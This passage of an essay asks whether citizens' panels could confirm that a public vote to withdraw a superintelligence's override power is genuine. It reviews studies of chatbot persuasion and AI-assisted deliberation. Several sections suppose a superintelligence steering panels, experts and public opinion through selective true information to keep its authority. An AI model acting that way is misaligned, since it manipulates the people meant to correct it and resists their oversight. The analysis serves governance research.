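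*Citizen's Climate Convention* (Pisani-Ferry, 2020), a report by two of the organisers, describes the aim as showing that citizens can overcome some of their divisions and produce precise proposals. That aim reasonably justifies the expert help, since 150 amateurs can't draft a housing law in seven weekends, but it would not justify the same help in a body meant to find out what people think. A panel deciding whether a change of mind is genuine needs someone to explain the law but not to steer it towards agreement.

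### Do the usual safeguards work?

Many organisers ask a board with members from each side to approve the briefing papers and witnesses, much as politicians from rival parties helped to approve the Tanzanian film. This is sensible, but neither the Tanzanian nor the Irish experiment compared a balanced event with an unbalanced one, so they can't show how much difference the balance made. Balance can also fail, as it did when the Irish pilot's two experts, chosen to disagree, agreed on two questions. Letting each side choose its own witnesses, and having those witnesses question one another, would make this less likely, though participants would still not hear an argument that neither side wanted to raise.

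Recruitment by attitude has better support. Kalayci and colleagues' simulation shows that it achieves something demographic quotas can't, and its use in South Korea shows that it is practical. Its weakness is that people can lie about their views to get a seat. Organisers can reduce this by asking for opinions before they invite anyone, as in the 1994 Manchester poll, because people who don't know that their answers affect their chance of a seat have little reason to lie. This works less well when the panel is already well known.

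A public lottery makes it hard to rig the final draw in secret, but it doesn't make it harder to influence who enters the pool. Baharav and Flanigan describe a lottery in which organisers publish a numbered list of 1,000 possible panels, without names, and draw a number in public. Any volunteer can work out their chance of selection by counting the panels they appear on. In tests on real data, limiting the lottery to 1,000 panels barely changed anyone's chances.

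Records of the discussions are patchier. Ireland broadcast its plenary sessions live. The French convention kept its group discussions and drafting confidential from the sixth session onwards to protect members from outside pressure, and even 30 researchers could not follow every table. Audits have worked at least once. A random check by the Irish assembly's staff exposed the recruiter, but only after the seven had voted.

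Running several panels on the same question, each with different members, witnesses and facilitators, would test the whole process at once. If they all reach the same answer, no single witness or facilitator can be responsible. The eight regional polls on electricity that Luskin and colleagues cite come closest to such a test, and their results were very similar. But comparing small panels reveals only large distortions. Two unbiased panels of 99 drawn from an evenly divided public can easily differ by as much as 14 points by chance, and two of 523 by about 6.

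The panels also need separate organisers. If eight panels read the same slanted booklet, they may well agree, and their agreement will make the slant harder to notice. Even with separate organisers, people on the side keener to attend would accept more invitations, so every panel could have the same bias unless its organiser also recruited by opinion.

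## How could a superintelligence manipulate such a body?

A human organiser who wants to bias a panel has to do so through the invitations, the witnesses or the ballot. A superintelligence that wanted to keep its override authority could do the same, and it could also talk to millions of people for years beforehand. Nobody can measure how persuasive such a system would be, but researchers have measured how far existing chatbots move political opinions, and a far more capable system could presumably move them at least as far.

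### How persuasive are chatbots?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people who are good at changing minds. Online participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation of about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for the proposal, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

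| Persuader | Shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practice against the AI that had beaten them, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

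The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy, as there was almost no correlation (0.05) between their sense that a partner had made things up and how many of the partner's claims were false.

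In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Most of the opinion change in Dallas faded over a similar period. The fading of an opinion change therefore doesn't show whether it came from balanced deliberation or a one-sided conversation.

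Two large experiments from 2025 found smaller but similar effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. About 40 per cent of one model's effect remained a month later. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Giving a model personal details about the participant added less than half a point to its effect, so little of current systems' persuasive power comes from tailoring.

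The other experiment concerned the 2024 American election. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, reports that six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. A chatbot supporting Trump moved Harris supporters by more than two points, and the effects were larger in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Few people changed how they planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) later found that seven newer models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements, in experiments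 with 19,145 people.

These figures are a poor guide to how persuasive a superintelligence would be, because they come from a few weak systems and a superintelligence could outthink every human persuader. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that each tenfold increase in computing power made the models about 1.6 points more persuasive. At that rate, a million times the computing power would add only about 10 points. But the trend was not reliable among the models that companies had trained in their own ways, and two versions of a single model differed by 3.5 points.

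### Does it work outside the laboratory?

In all these experiments, people agreed to spend several minutes talking about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that agreement in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

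The researchers conclude that laboratory experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, likewise distinguish receiving a message from accepting it, and participants in laboratory studies always receive it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence so far that AI persuasion works outside the laboratory, although every campaign and intelligence agency could use it.

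This is more reassuring for elections than for mini-publics. A mini-public pays people to give one question their full attention for days, and the covert chatbot did not have that kind of attention. If a persuasive system has access to the event, the 21-point result may be more relevant.

Even so, the one-to-one results may not carry over to a well-run mini-public. The chatbot in the experiments had no opponent, whereas in a deliberative poll the other side has its own witnesses, and a dozen other people at the table may notice a weak argument or supply a missing fact. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that a later correction could reverse the effect of a chatbot that had promoted a conspiracy theory. A moderator who gives everybody equal time also removes much of the AI's speed advantage. But none of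 these studies tested a persuasive AI in a moderated group with informed opponents, so its effect there is unknown.

The closest comparison is *DeliberationBench*, in which 4,088 Americans discussed proposals from earlier deliberative polls with one of six ordinary chatbots. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. However, opinions spread slightly further apart after the private chats, whereas the polls had brought them closer together. Group discussion apparently has some effects that private conversation lacks, though the increase in spread was not clearly larger than in a control group that discussed travel.

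### The AI already in the room

In some deliberations, software already does jobs that people used to do. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes Stanford's online platform, which more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025. Groups of about 8 to 15 talk by video without a human moderator. The software manages the speaking queue and the agenda, and sends quiet members private messages encouraging them to speak. It can also analyse the conversation as it happens and suggest an argument the group has neglected to a particular person.

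Researchers in Finland randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform with an automated one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. Gelauff and colleagues report that a trial in Nepal, which had more technical difficulties, had mostly similar results. This is good evidence that an automated moderator with no preferred outcome does little harm. The trials didn't test a moderator with a preference, which could suggest arguments to a participant in private messages that the rest of the group can't see or answer.

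Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine has more influence because it drafts the group's conclusions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), about five people each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The program counted the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the leading drafts. Members then ranked these drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the program used to produce revised versions for a second vote.

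In 75 of the groups, a trained human mediator, who could earn a cash bonus, wrote a statement to compete with the AI's. Members preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions. In an online assembly with a representative British sample, different groups tended to move in the same direction on controversial questions, and the researchers found that bias in the AI did not explain this.

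That check is reassuring about a system with no stake in the answer, but a drafter with a stake could exploit the fact that a group will usually accept many different statements. Suppose four in five members would endorse "the authority needs an independent review", and as many would endorse "the authority should stay in force during an independent review". Whoever drafts the statement decides whether the authority stays in force during the review, and the members will sincerely say that the text reflects their views.

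*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two objections to the design. Volpe argues that aiming at consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, targets and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept that such a system's opacity can undermine its legitimacy. They want fairness rules in its design and tools that continuously check whether the system follows them.

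Few public bodies could carry out such checks today. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes institutions that depend on private suppliers, lack staff who understand the tools, and routinely waive their right to audit them. AI for deliberation has no established standard, whereas election technology has international monitoring norms. Automated summaries also tend to overstate agreement, which neither participants nor organisers can easily detect when there are thousands of contributions.

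Participants' trust in the process cannot replace an audit. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 181 people, some of whom saw an AI-built display of other people's experiences and predicted opinions. Those who saw it rated the decisions as more legitimate, even though the decisions went against their own preferences. This effect would help people accept a fair decision they dislike, but it might equally help them accept an unfair one.

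### Where a superintelligence could apply influence

There is no superintelligence to study, so this section is based on argument rather than evidence. Such a system could influence what happens at the assembly or poll, the experts and organisers who prepare it, or the whole society during the years before it.

Influence at the event is the easiest to limit. Organisers can use human moderators, record every session and ask members to hand in their phones. Limiting influence is easier in a deliberative poll that keeps people in one hotel for a weekend than in a citizens' assembly, whose members go home for weeks between sessions and will naturally consult their usual sources, which may include AI systems, about things they didn't understand.

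The experts are harder to protect. By the time of a revocation, economists, lawyers and engineers would probably have relied on the system for years. It might be the only source of detailed information about its own performance, and the only one able to forecast what would happen if the authority ended. An honest, independent and well-qualified witness could then still repeat the system's account. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a similar worry, that a misaligned AI could use persuasion to influence its auditors. Separating witnesses from the organisers, or letting each side choose its own, wouldn't help if the witnesses on both sides had learned what they know from the system.

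Influence on the whole society is the hardest kind to exclude, because the usual safeguards of a mini-public are designed to make it resemble the public. Suppose 60 per cent of people would favour revocation if they knew everything relevant, but years of slanted information have reduced support to 45 per cent. A perfectly representative sample will start with 45 per cent in favour. Quotas on opinion will make the panel match the manipulated public more closely.

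Deliberation could still undo some of the damage. If the public had only forgotten arguments that a few critics still remembered, those critics could appear as witnesses, and support might climb back towards 60 per cent. The filter would then be working as Fishkin intends. It would fail if the superintelligence had also influenced the critics, or had changed what everyone regards as the two sides of the question. The organisers would then invite speakers from both recognised sides, members would hear a balanced debate between them, and the panel would honestly report what the manipulated public thinks on reflection.

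A control group would not reveal the problem, because its members would have lived through the same years of influence as the participants. If participants learned something important at the event but drifted back over the following months to the opinions the system had encouraged, an observer might also wrongly conclude that the event had only created a temporary mood.

The strongest reason to doubt that this could happen is the one-point result that Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks. It need not stay at one point, however. Suppose each further eight weeks adds another point, and a share *r* of the existing shift survives each period. The total then levels off at

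1 ÷ (1 − *r*) points

If half of each shift in opinion survives, continuous persuasion never moves opinion by more than 2 points. If nine tenths survives, it can move opinion by up to 10 points, enough to turn a majority of 55 per cent into a minority of 45. The chatbot experiments suggest that these shifts fade quickly, which favours the smaller figure. But participants in those experiments went back to friends and news sources that nobody had tried to influence. In a society where everyone uses the same system, there may be little to reverse the shifts.

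This calculation is crude and assumes a persuader no better than the chatbots of 2026, but it shows why a small effect over eight weeks is weak reassurance about the effect over decades. A society could learn more from much longer field experiments, but only while some people still didn't use the system and could serve as a comparison.

### When the information is true

Lies are the easier form of manipulation to prevent. Costello and colleagues found that chatbots could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as readily as they could lower it, but that instructing a model to be accurate made it much less able to promote them. Accuracy rules can therefore help a lot when the conclusion is false, but they help less when there are true things to say on both sides, as there would be about a revocation.

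Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Selective truth falls between the two, because people can't inspect the reasons that were left out. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) includes a warning that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

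Yet every answer omits something. A teacher with one hour on the French Revolution leaves out nearly all of it, and nobody calls that manipulation. Roughly, selection seems to become manipulative when the speaker chooses facts because they support a conclusion rather than because they are important. This test is hard to apply, because an outsider can't observe the speaker's reasons and the two sides often disagree about which facts are important.

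An investigator also couldn't infer from a change in opinion alone that anyone had intended it. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, found that a chatbot told only to provide relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief by about 12 points, with no detectable difference from one told to persuade. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which used spoken conversations, chatbots shifted opinions even without instructions to persuade.

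A benevolent superintelligence might also select which information to present. Suppose it believes that the public is feeling the temptation its authority was meant to guard against, and that revoking this authority would end in disaster. If someone asks whether the authority still serves any purpose, the system could list every consideration for and against, or it could emphasise the dangers it considers most serious, as a good doctor does when a patient is about to stop taking an important medicine. The system could reasonably think that the founders gave it authority for this situation.

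A system interested only in keeping its power would give the same answer as a benevolent one. Refusing to discuss the subject wouldn't make a benevolent system neutral, because people might then decide without facts that only it could provide. Any policy it adopts will favour one side to some extent, so a society can't eliminate the problem by building a system with good intentions.

### Which defences would help?

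Banning AI from the event is probably worthwhile, and little would be lost, since the Finnish trial suggests that human moderators do the job about as well. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, support a wider use of AI in public discussion, but even they would keep language models at a distance from formal decisions. A ban covers AI moderators, drafters and advisers at the event, but it can't remove what members and witnesses already believe when they arrive.

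Human-written briefings have the same limitation, because their writers may rely on research that the system produced even if they never open a chatbot. Requiring writers to give a source for every important claim, and to mark the claims that nobody has confirmed without the system's help, would at least show members where they were trusting it. Members might learn before the vote, for example, that nobody had independently confirmed any of the forecasts of what would follow a revocation.

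Organisers may still want to question the system, since it could know things that nobody else does. The finding on AI limited to a human pace supports making it testify in public, in limited time, with an opponent who can reply. This would remove the advantage today's chatbots get from the amount they say. But a superintelligence might also choose its words better than any human, in which case it would still have an advantage with the same number of words.

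A more ambitious idea is to give members rival AI advisers, one for each side. An adviser could find an omission that a human would miss, and checking a claim may be easier than inventing a persuasive one. But a contest between advocates favours the truth only if their abilities are similar. Chen and colleagues found that persuasiveness varies even among commercial models, with Anthropic's Claude models ranking highest and xAI's Grok lowest. An adviser far weaker than the superintelligence could lose even with the better case. One of equal ability would be another superintelligence, which might have its own interest in how much authority such systems have.

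The companies that supply the advisers would gain power as well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even when both sides have equally good AI, its makers can influence the outcome by deciding which positions it will argue for. If one company supplied both advisers, members might hear a lively debate that left out the points the company wanted to avoid.

Parallel panels can't expose an error that they all share, whether it comes from a slanted booklet or from the society around them. If *S* is the shared error, *σ* is the typical size of each panel's separate error, and there are *n* panels, the average result will typically miss by about

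√(*S*² + *σ*² ÷ *n*)

Adding panels reduces the sampling error but not the error that all the panels share. In the example where support for revocation has fallen from 60 to 45 per cent, one panel of 500 that uncovered none of the missing arguments would report about 45 per cent, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. Eight such panels together would also report about 45 per cent, with a margin of 1.5 points. Their result would still be wrong by 15 points, but it would look far more reliable than one panel's.

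People are likely to find this agreement between panels more convincing than they should. Enríquez and colleagues describe correlation neglect, a common mistake in which people treat connected sources as independent and become too confident. Eight panels with different organisers, members and witnesses would look independent. But if the witnesses had all formed their views in one information environment, the panels' agreement would mostly be evidence of that shared environment.

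To detect a shared error, a society needs a comparison from outside that environment. It could ask a panel in a country that had never used the system to go through the same evidence. Foreigners have different values, so their verdict couldn't replace the public's, but they might raise an argument nobody at home had thought of. Before creating the authority, the society could also store the best arguments for and against it on paper in several places, and later read them to the panel. Those arguments would predate the system's influence, but also everything people had learned since, and the members would have to decide how much of that learning to trust.

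## Could such a body certify that a revocation is genuine?

Suppose a laboratory accident nearly starts a pandemic, and a society responds by giving a superintelligence the power to block any law that loosens limits on research into dangerous viruses. Thirty years later, 55 per cent of voters want to withdraw that power, and a mini-public has to judge whether their change of mind is genuine.

The new majority may only be in a passing mood. For example, the system may have blocked a popular cancer-research bill last month, leaving people furious, but most of them will have calmed down by next year. Or people may have learned from experience. Perhaps good vaccines now exist, or the system has blocked forty harmless laws and no dangerous ones. Or their values may have slowly changed, so that they believe what their parents believed about the danger but mind it less. Attitudes may simply have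 drifted, or a company that would profit from the research may have spent thirty years encouraging people to mind the danger less.

A revocation that comes from a mood is impulsive, but any reasonable founder would have wanted to allow one that comes from learning. Slow changes of values are harder to classify. Ireland's change of mind on abortion owed much to younger voters replacing older ones, and that doesn't make it a mistake. But the founders of an override authority may have created it because they expected their grandchildren to forget what the accident was like. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition as ways in which preferences change. It also points out that an AI system can avoid shifting people's preferences in undesirable ways only if someone has first distinguished legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. There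 is no agreed way to do that.

### Which of these can deliberation detect?

Deliberation should be fairly good at detecting when support for revocation is only a passing mood. Members who arrive angry about last month's bill spend several days hearing evidence about thirty years of decisions. If the organisers ask them again a year later, most of the anger will have gone, and anyone who wanted revocation only because of the bill will probably have changed sides.

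Some apparent changes of mind are random variation rather than moods. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated six of these choices in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answer to the same choice about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some participants showed a pattern, such as considering fewer of the patients' characteristics over time, while others seemed to vary at random. Revocation involves many trade-offs, so a survey about it would pick up a fair amount of this noise.

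Learning and a change of values are much harder to tell apart, because both produce opinions that survive deliberation. Suppose the panel hears all the facts about the vaccines and the blocked laws. Members who had already learned from those facts will keep their opinion because the facts support it, and members whose values have changed will keep theirs because they never disagreed with the founders about the facts. Both groups will do well on a knowledge quiz, and neither will have changed its answer a year later.

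*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a similar limit on AI systems that try to satisfy informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more. This approach deals with mistaken beliefs but leaves open what to do when the informed preferences themselves change. A mini-public has the same limit because it is meant to find out the informed preferences of real people. It can expose an induced change that depends on a falsehood, such as a belief that the accident never happened, but is unlikely to expose one that works through true facts and different priorities.

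Asking members for their reasons helps less than one might expect. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people in two cities how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the left from the right (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly swapped about seven answers for ones on the other side of the scale, then asked them to explain some of the answers on the sheet. They corrected only 22 per cent of the altered answers they had to explain. For the others, they often gave knowledgeable and coherent arguments for a position they had rejected minutes before. People who called themselves politically engaged, or certain of their views, were no better at noticing the changes. Ninety-two per cent accepted an overall score that put them in the opposite political camp.

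Their voting intentions also moved towards the false score, by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points among people with unaltered answers. This shift may not generalize. In Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions. An American version, *Depolarizing American voters*, found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the rival candidate, but reports this only as a momentary effect.

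Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. A survey might therefore be able to detect a planted opinion by asking people how sure they are. But those participants had held the planted opinion for only a few minutes, and someone who has absorbed one over thirty years would have no reason to feel less sure of it. The Swedish experiment shows that a good reason for an opinion is weak evidence of where the opinion came from.

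Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model the problem mathematically. In their model, a person's state of mind determines how much they value each of an AI system's actions, and those actions can change that state. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he will become a believer and want more. Showing them is worth −100 to Bob as he is now and +100 to Bob as a believer. A system that maximizes his total satisfaction, judged by his preferences at each moment, will turn him into a believer because the later gains outweigh the single loss of 100. A system that always follows his initial preferences won't show him any conspiracy theories, but if he was already a believer when it started, it will keep him one permanently.

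A society faces the same dilemma with an override authority. Whoever can shape the later majority gets their way if that majority always wins, but the founders' mistakes become permanent if the founders always win.

Carroll and colleagues add that one can retell Bob's story with the same numbers and make the influence look desirable. For example, few people would object if the system were introducing Bob to opera, which he hates now but would come to love. So the formal structure alone may not be enough to determine which influence is acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that one can't tell from expressed preferences whether an AI system respects people's agency or gains their compliance by shaping what they want.

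The missing facts are about the society's history, so part of the inquiry has to be done outside the panel. If people learned from experience, support for revocation should have risen after the events they mention, mostly among people who knew about them. If a company induced the change, support should have risen with exposure to its campaign. Historians and statisticians could look for these patterns and report to the panel. This would help only if the records were reliable, and the superintelligence may have kept them.

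### How to run the test

A strong test would use several panels, each with its own organiser who doesn't depend on the superintelligence for recruitment, briefing or moderation. Three panels of 500 people would be large enough for useful statistics. The ballot should offer several options between keeping the authority and ending it, so that researchers can check whether members' choices fit their reasons.

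The briefing should include the founders' reasons for creating the authority, because members can't judge whether experience has resolved the founders' fears unless they know what those fears were. Ideally, the founders would have written down, when they created it, what they would accept as a good reason to end it. Thirty years later, a panel can check a condition such as "End this once a reliable vaccine exists." Such a document would also help with slow changes in values, by showing whether the founders hoped their descendants' attitudes would develop or created the authority to guard against such change.

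Each organiser should recruit about twice as many people as the panel needs and draw lots to decide who attends. Those not chosen form a control group that was just as willing to come. Organisers could also repeat questions both within and between sessions, as Keswani and colleagues did with their six choices. Someone who gives opposite answers an hour apart, having heard nothing new in between, is unsure rather than persuaded.

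Members should vote once, in secret, after the discussion ends. An independent body could give each member a code number so researchers can match votes with later answers without identifying anyone. Everyone should answer the survey again a year later, because the Dallas participants drifted most of the way back to their old opinions within ten months.

A revocation might count as confirmed if it meets three conditions, though the thresholds here are invented. First, at least 55 per cent of each panel votes to end the authority, which exceeds half by slightly more than the 4.4-point margin of error for 500 people. Second, members who can correctly state the founders' reasons support ending it at least as strongly as those who can't. Third, a year later, most people in each panel still want to end it, as do most people in the control group.

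The test measures whether an existing majority still supports revocation after hearing the best case against it, so it can work even if nobody changes their mind. If support collapses during the event, the majority was probably impulsive. If support holds up in the panels but collapses in the control group, the members have a considered opinion that the public no longer shares, and the sensible response is to publish their reasons and hold another vote. If the panels support revocation on the last day but not a year later, the result is as ambiguous as it was in Dallas, and the organisers should report it as ambiguous, not as a refusal.

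The superintelligence can go on persuading people during that year, but a shorter wait would give a mood less time to pass.

### What would a confirmation be worth?

Nobody knows how accurate such a test would be. The following numbers are all invented and only show how the reasoning works.

Suppose that, before the panels meet, a revocation is equally likely to be considered or impulsive, and that the panels confirm 85 per cent of considered revocations and 25 per cent of impulsive ones. Out of 100 of each kind, they would confirm 85 considered revocations and 25 impulsive ones, so the probability that a confirmed revocation is considered is 85/110, or 77 per cent. They would refuse 15 considered revocations and 75 impulsive ones, so the probability that a refused revocation is considered is 15/90, or 17 per cent.

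Suppose the superintelligence can steer the panels so well that they confirm both kinds equally often. The verdict then no longer depends on what the public really thinks, and the probability stays at 50 per cent whatever the panels decide. This is true whether they confirm 10 per cent of each kind or 90 per cent.

Steering may also be partial and in a known direction. Suppose everybody knows that the system resists revocation and that this cuts confirmation rates to 40 per cent for considered revocations and 5 per cent for impulsive ones.

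| Invented case | Considered revocations confirmed | Impulsive revocations confirmed | Probability of "considered" after a confirmation | Probability of "considered" after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85% | 25% | 77% | 17% |
| Steering that makes the rates equal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Known resistance to revocation | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

A confirmation now raises the probability that the revocation is considered from 50 to 89 per cent, because few impulsive majorities would overcome that resistance. A refusal lowers it only to 39 per cent, because the panels also reject most considered revocations. So when a system is known to want to keep its authority, people should give a confirmation more weight than a refusal.

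The figure of 89 per cent assumes that pressure defeats moods more easily than it defeats considered opinions, which is plausible but not certain. If the system halved both original rates, to 42.5 and 12.5 per cent, a confirmation would put the probability at 77 per cent, the same as without steering, and a refusal would put it at 40 per cent. It is therefore safer to conclude that steering weakens a refusal as evidence than that it strengthens a confirmation.

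People also have to judge the direction of the steering correctly. A rival company or a foreign government might want the authority gone, and the superintelligence might favour revocation if it expected the replacement to give it wider powers. If someone pushed the confirmation rates up to 95 and 60 per cent, a confirmation would raise the probability that the revocation is genuine only to 61 per cent.

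These calculations all leave out slow, induced changes of values. Suppose a revocation is equally likely to come from a mood, learning or an induced change, and the panels confirm 25 per cent of revocations that come from moods and 85 per cent of those that come from each of the other two. After a confirmation, the probabilities are about 13 per cent for a mood and 44 per cent each for learning and an induced change. Confirmation makes a mood unlikely, but it does not help distinguish learning from inducement. Knowing each party's goals helps a little, because a system that aims to keep its authority is unlikely to have spent years encouraging people to remove it.

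### The nearest proposals

Several writers have proposed ways for people to keep control of very powerful AI, but their proposals deal with other decisions. The oldest, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), describes an AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and acts on it. Before setting the AI irrevocably in motion, the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no. Yudkowsky was unsure whether the plan would need one.

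The Last Judge decides before the system starts, so the role can't help a society that wants to withdraw an authority thirty years later. For that, Yudkowsky relied on an escape hatch in the design, which would make the system shut down or replace itself with something else if humanity's extrapolated wishes were against it. A momentary whim would count for something, but the horror that people would predictably feel later could outweigh it. The AI itself would do this filtering of impulsive opinion, so people who doubted its judgement would have to rely on it to decide whether their doubt was genuine.

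Yudkowsky also warned that the Last Judge could give the past a veto over the future. Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by much of what Americans of 2000 count as progress. The founders' reasons for an override authority pose the same danger, so a panel should know those reasons but shouldn't require a revocation to satisfy them.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, think companies and countries would be better off slowing down together, but each fears that the others will race ahead. They compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters who could catch a stag together chase hares instead because they have lost trust in one another. To restore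 that trust, the parties need verification and a witness they all believe. A panel on revocation would need the same independence, but the essay is about how fast companies develop AI, not about taking power back from a system that already has it.

A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) described a three-stage process for writing a global constitution for AI. It would begin with a mass consultation through chatbots, continue with online discussions moderated by AI facilitators, and end with citizens' assemblies around the world and a concluding global one. The global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts, which is the closest the plan comes to revocation. However, it would be revising a set of principles with no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The early stages also depend on AI models, which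 Landemore concedes are not neutral. Relying on them may be acceptable for consulting hundreds of millions of people quickly, but it would defeat the purpose of a test that has to be independent of the AI.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well placed to say what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are too slow and lack the expertise to diagnose a technical fault, and in an emergency they can do little except set limits in advance on what officials may do. The essay doesn't discuss revocation, but this division of work is useful there too. Specialists are better at judging how dangerous the viruses still are, and the panel is better at deciding whether that danger justifies the authority. Nobody should have to wait a year for three panels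 if the system malfunctions, so an assembly could agree beforehand on when officials may suspend the system.

*Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines the arrangement closest to the hypothetical case. A superintelligence has power over one limited domain, and human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role and must periodically reauthorise it. Rost tests this arrangement against six requirements drawn mainly from theories of legitimate government and finds structural failures on four: legitimacy, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience when something goes wrong. The failures come largely from the gap in ability between citizens and the system, which leaves citizens unable to evaluate it for themselves. Rost analyses whether people could really use their power to override the system, but offers no way to tell whether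 a decision to use it is considered.

### Should a revocation need a certificate?

Many people will feel that withdrawing consent should not require a certificate. A patient can normally refuse an operation at the last minute without proving they have thought about it. Rost notes that delegating power to bodies such as central banks works because those who delegate it can monitor its use and take it back. The objection becomes stronger after thirty years, because many voters by then will never have agreed to the authority.

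An authority that people can end on a whim won't protect them from their whims, but this justifies only a delay in ending it. A society could let a confirmed revocation take effect at once and require an unconfirmed one to pass a second vote two years later. The panels could then delay a majority but not stop it. The objection does succeed against a panel with a permanent veto, and Lafont's complaint about obeying a judgement one had no part in would also apply. With the invented numbers, a panel's refusal to confirm still leaves a 39 per cent chance that the revocation is considered, so a refusal is a poor reason to block it for ever.

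Testing only the revocation would also be one-sided. The founders granted the authority just after a frightening accident, when an impulsive decision is most likely, and a persuasive system may have helped them make it. The fair response is to apply the same test to the original grant, and again at intervals while the authority lasts. Periodic renewal, as in the arrangement Rost describes, can go further by making the authority lapse unless people choose to keep it. This seems the better default when the system wants to stay in power, since its influence makes a vote to continue less trustworthy than a vote to stop. But a bad public mood on the renewal date could end a useful safeguard, and everyone would know years ahead when to concentrate their campaigning. A short extension followed by a second vote would address the first problem but not the second.

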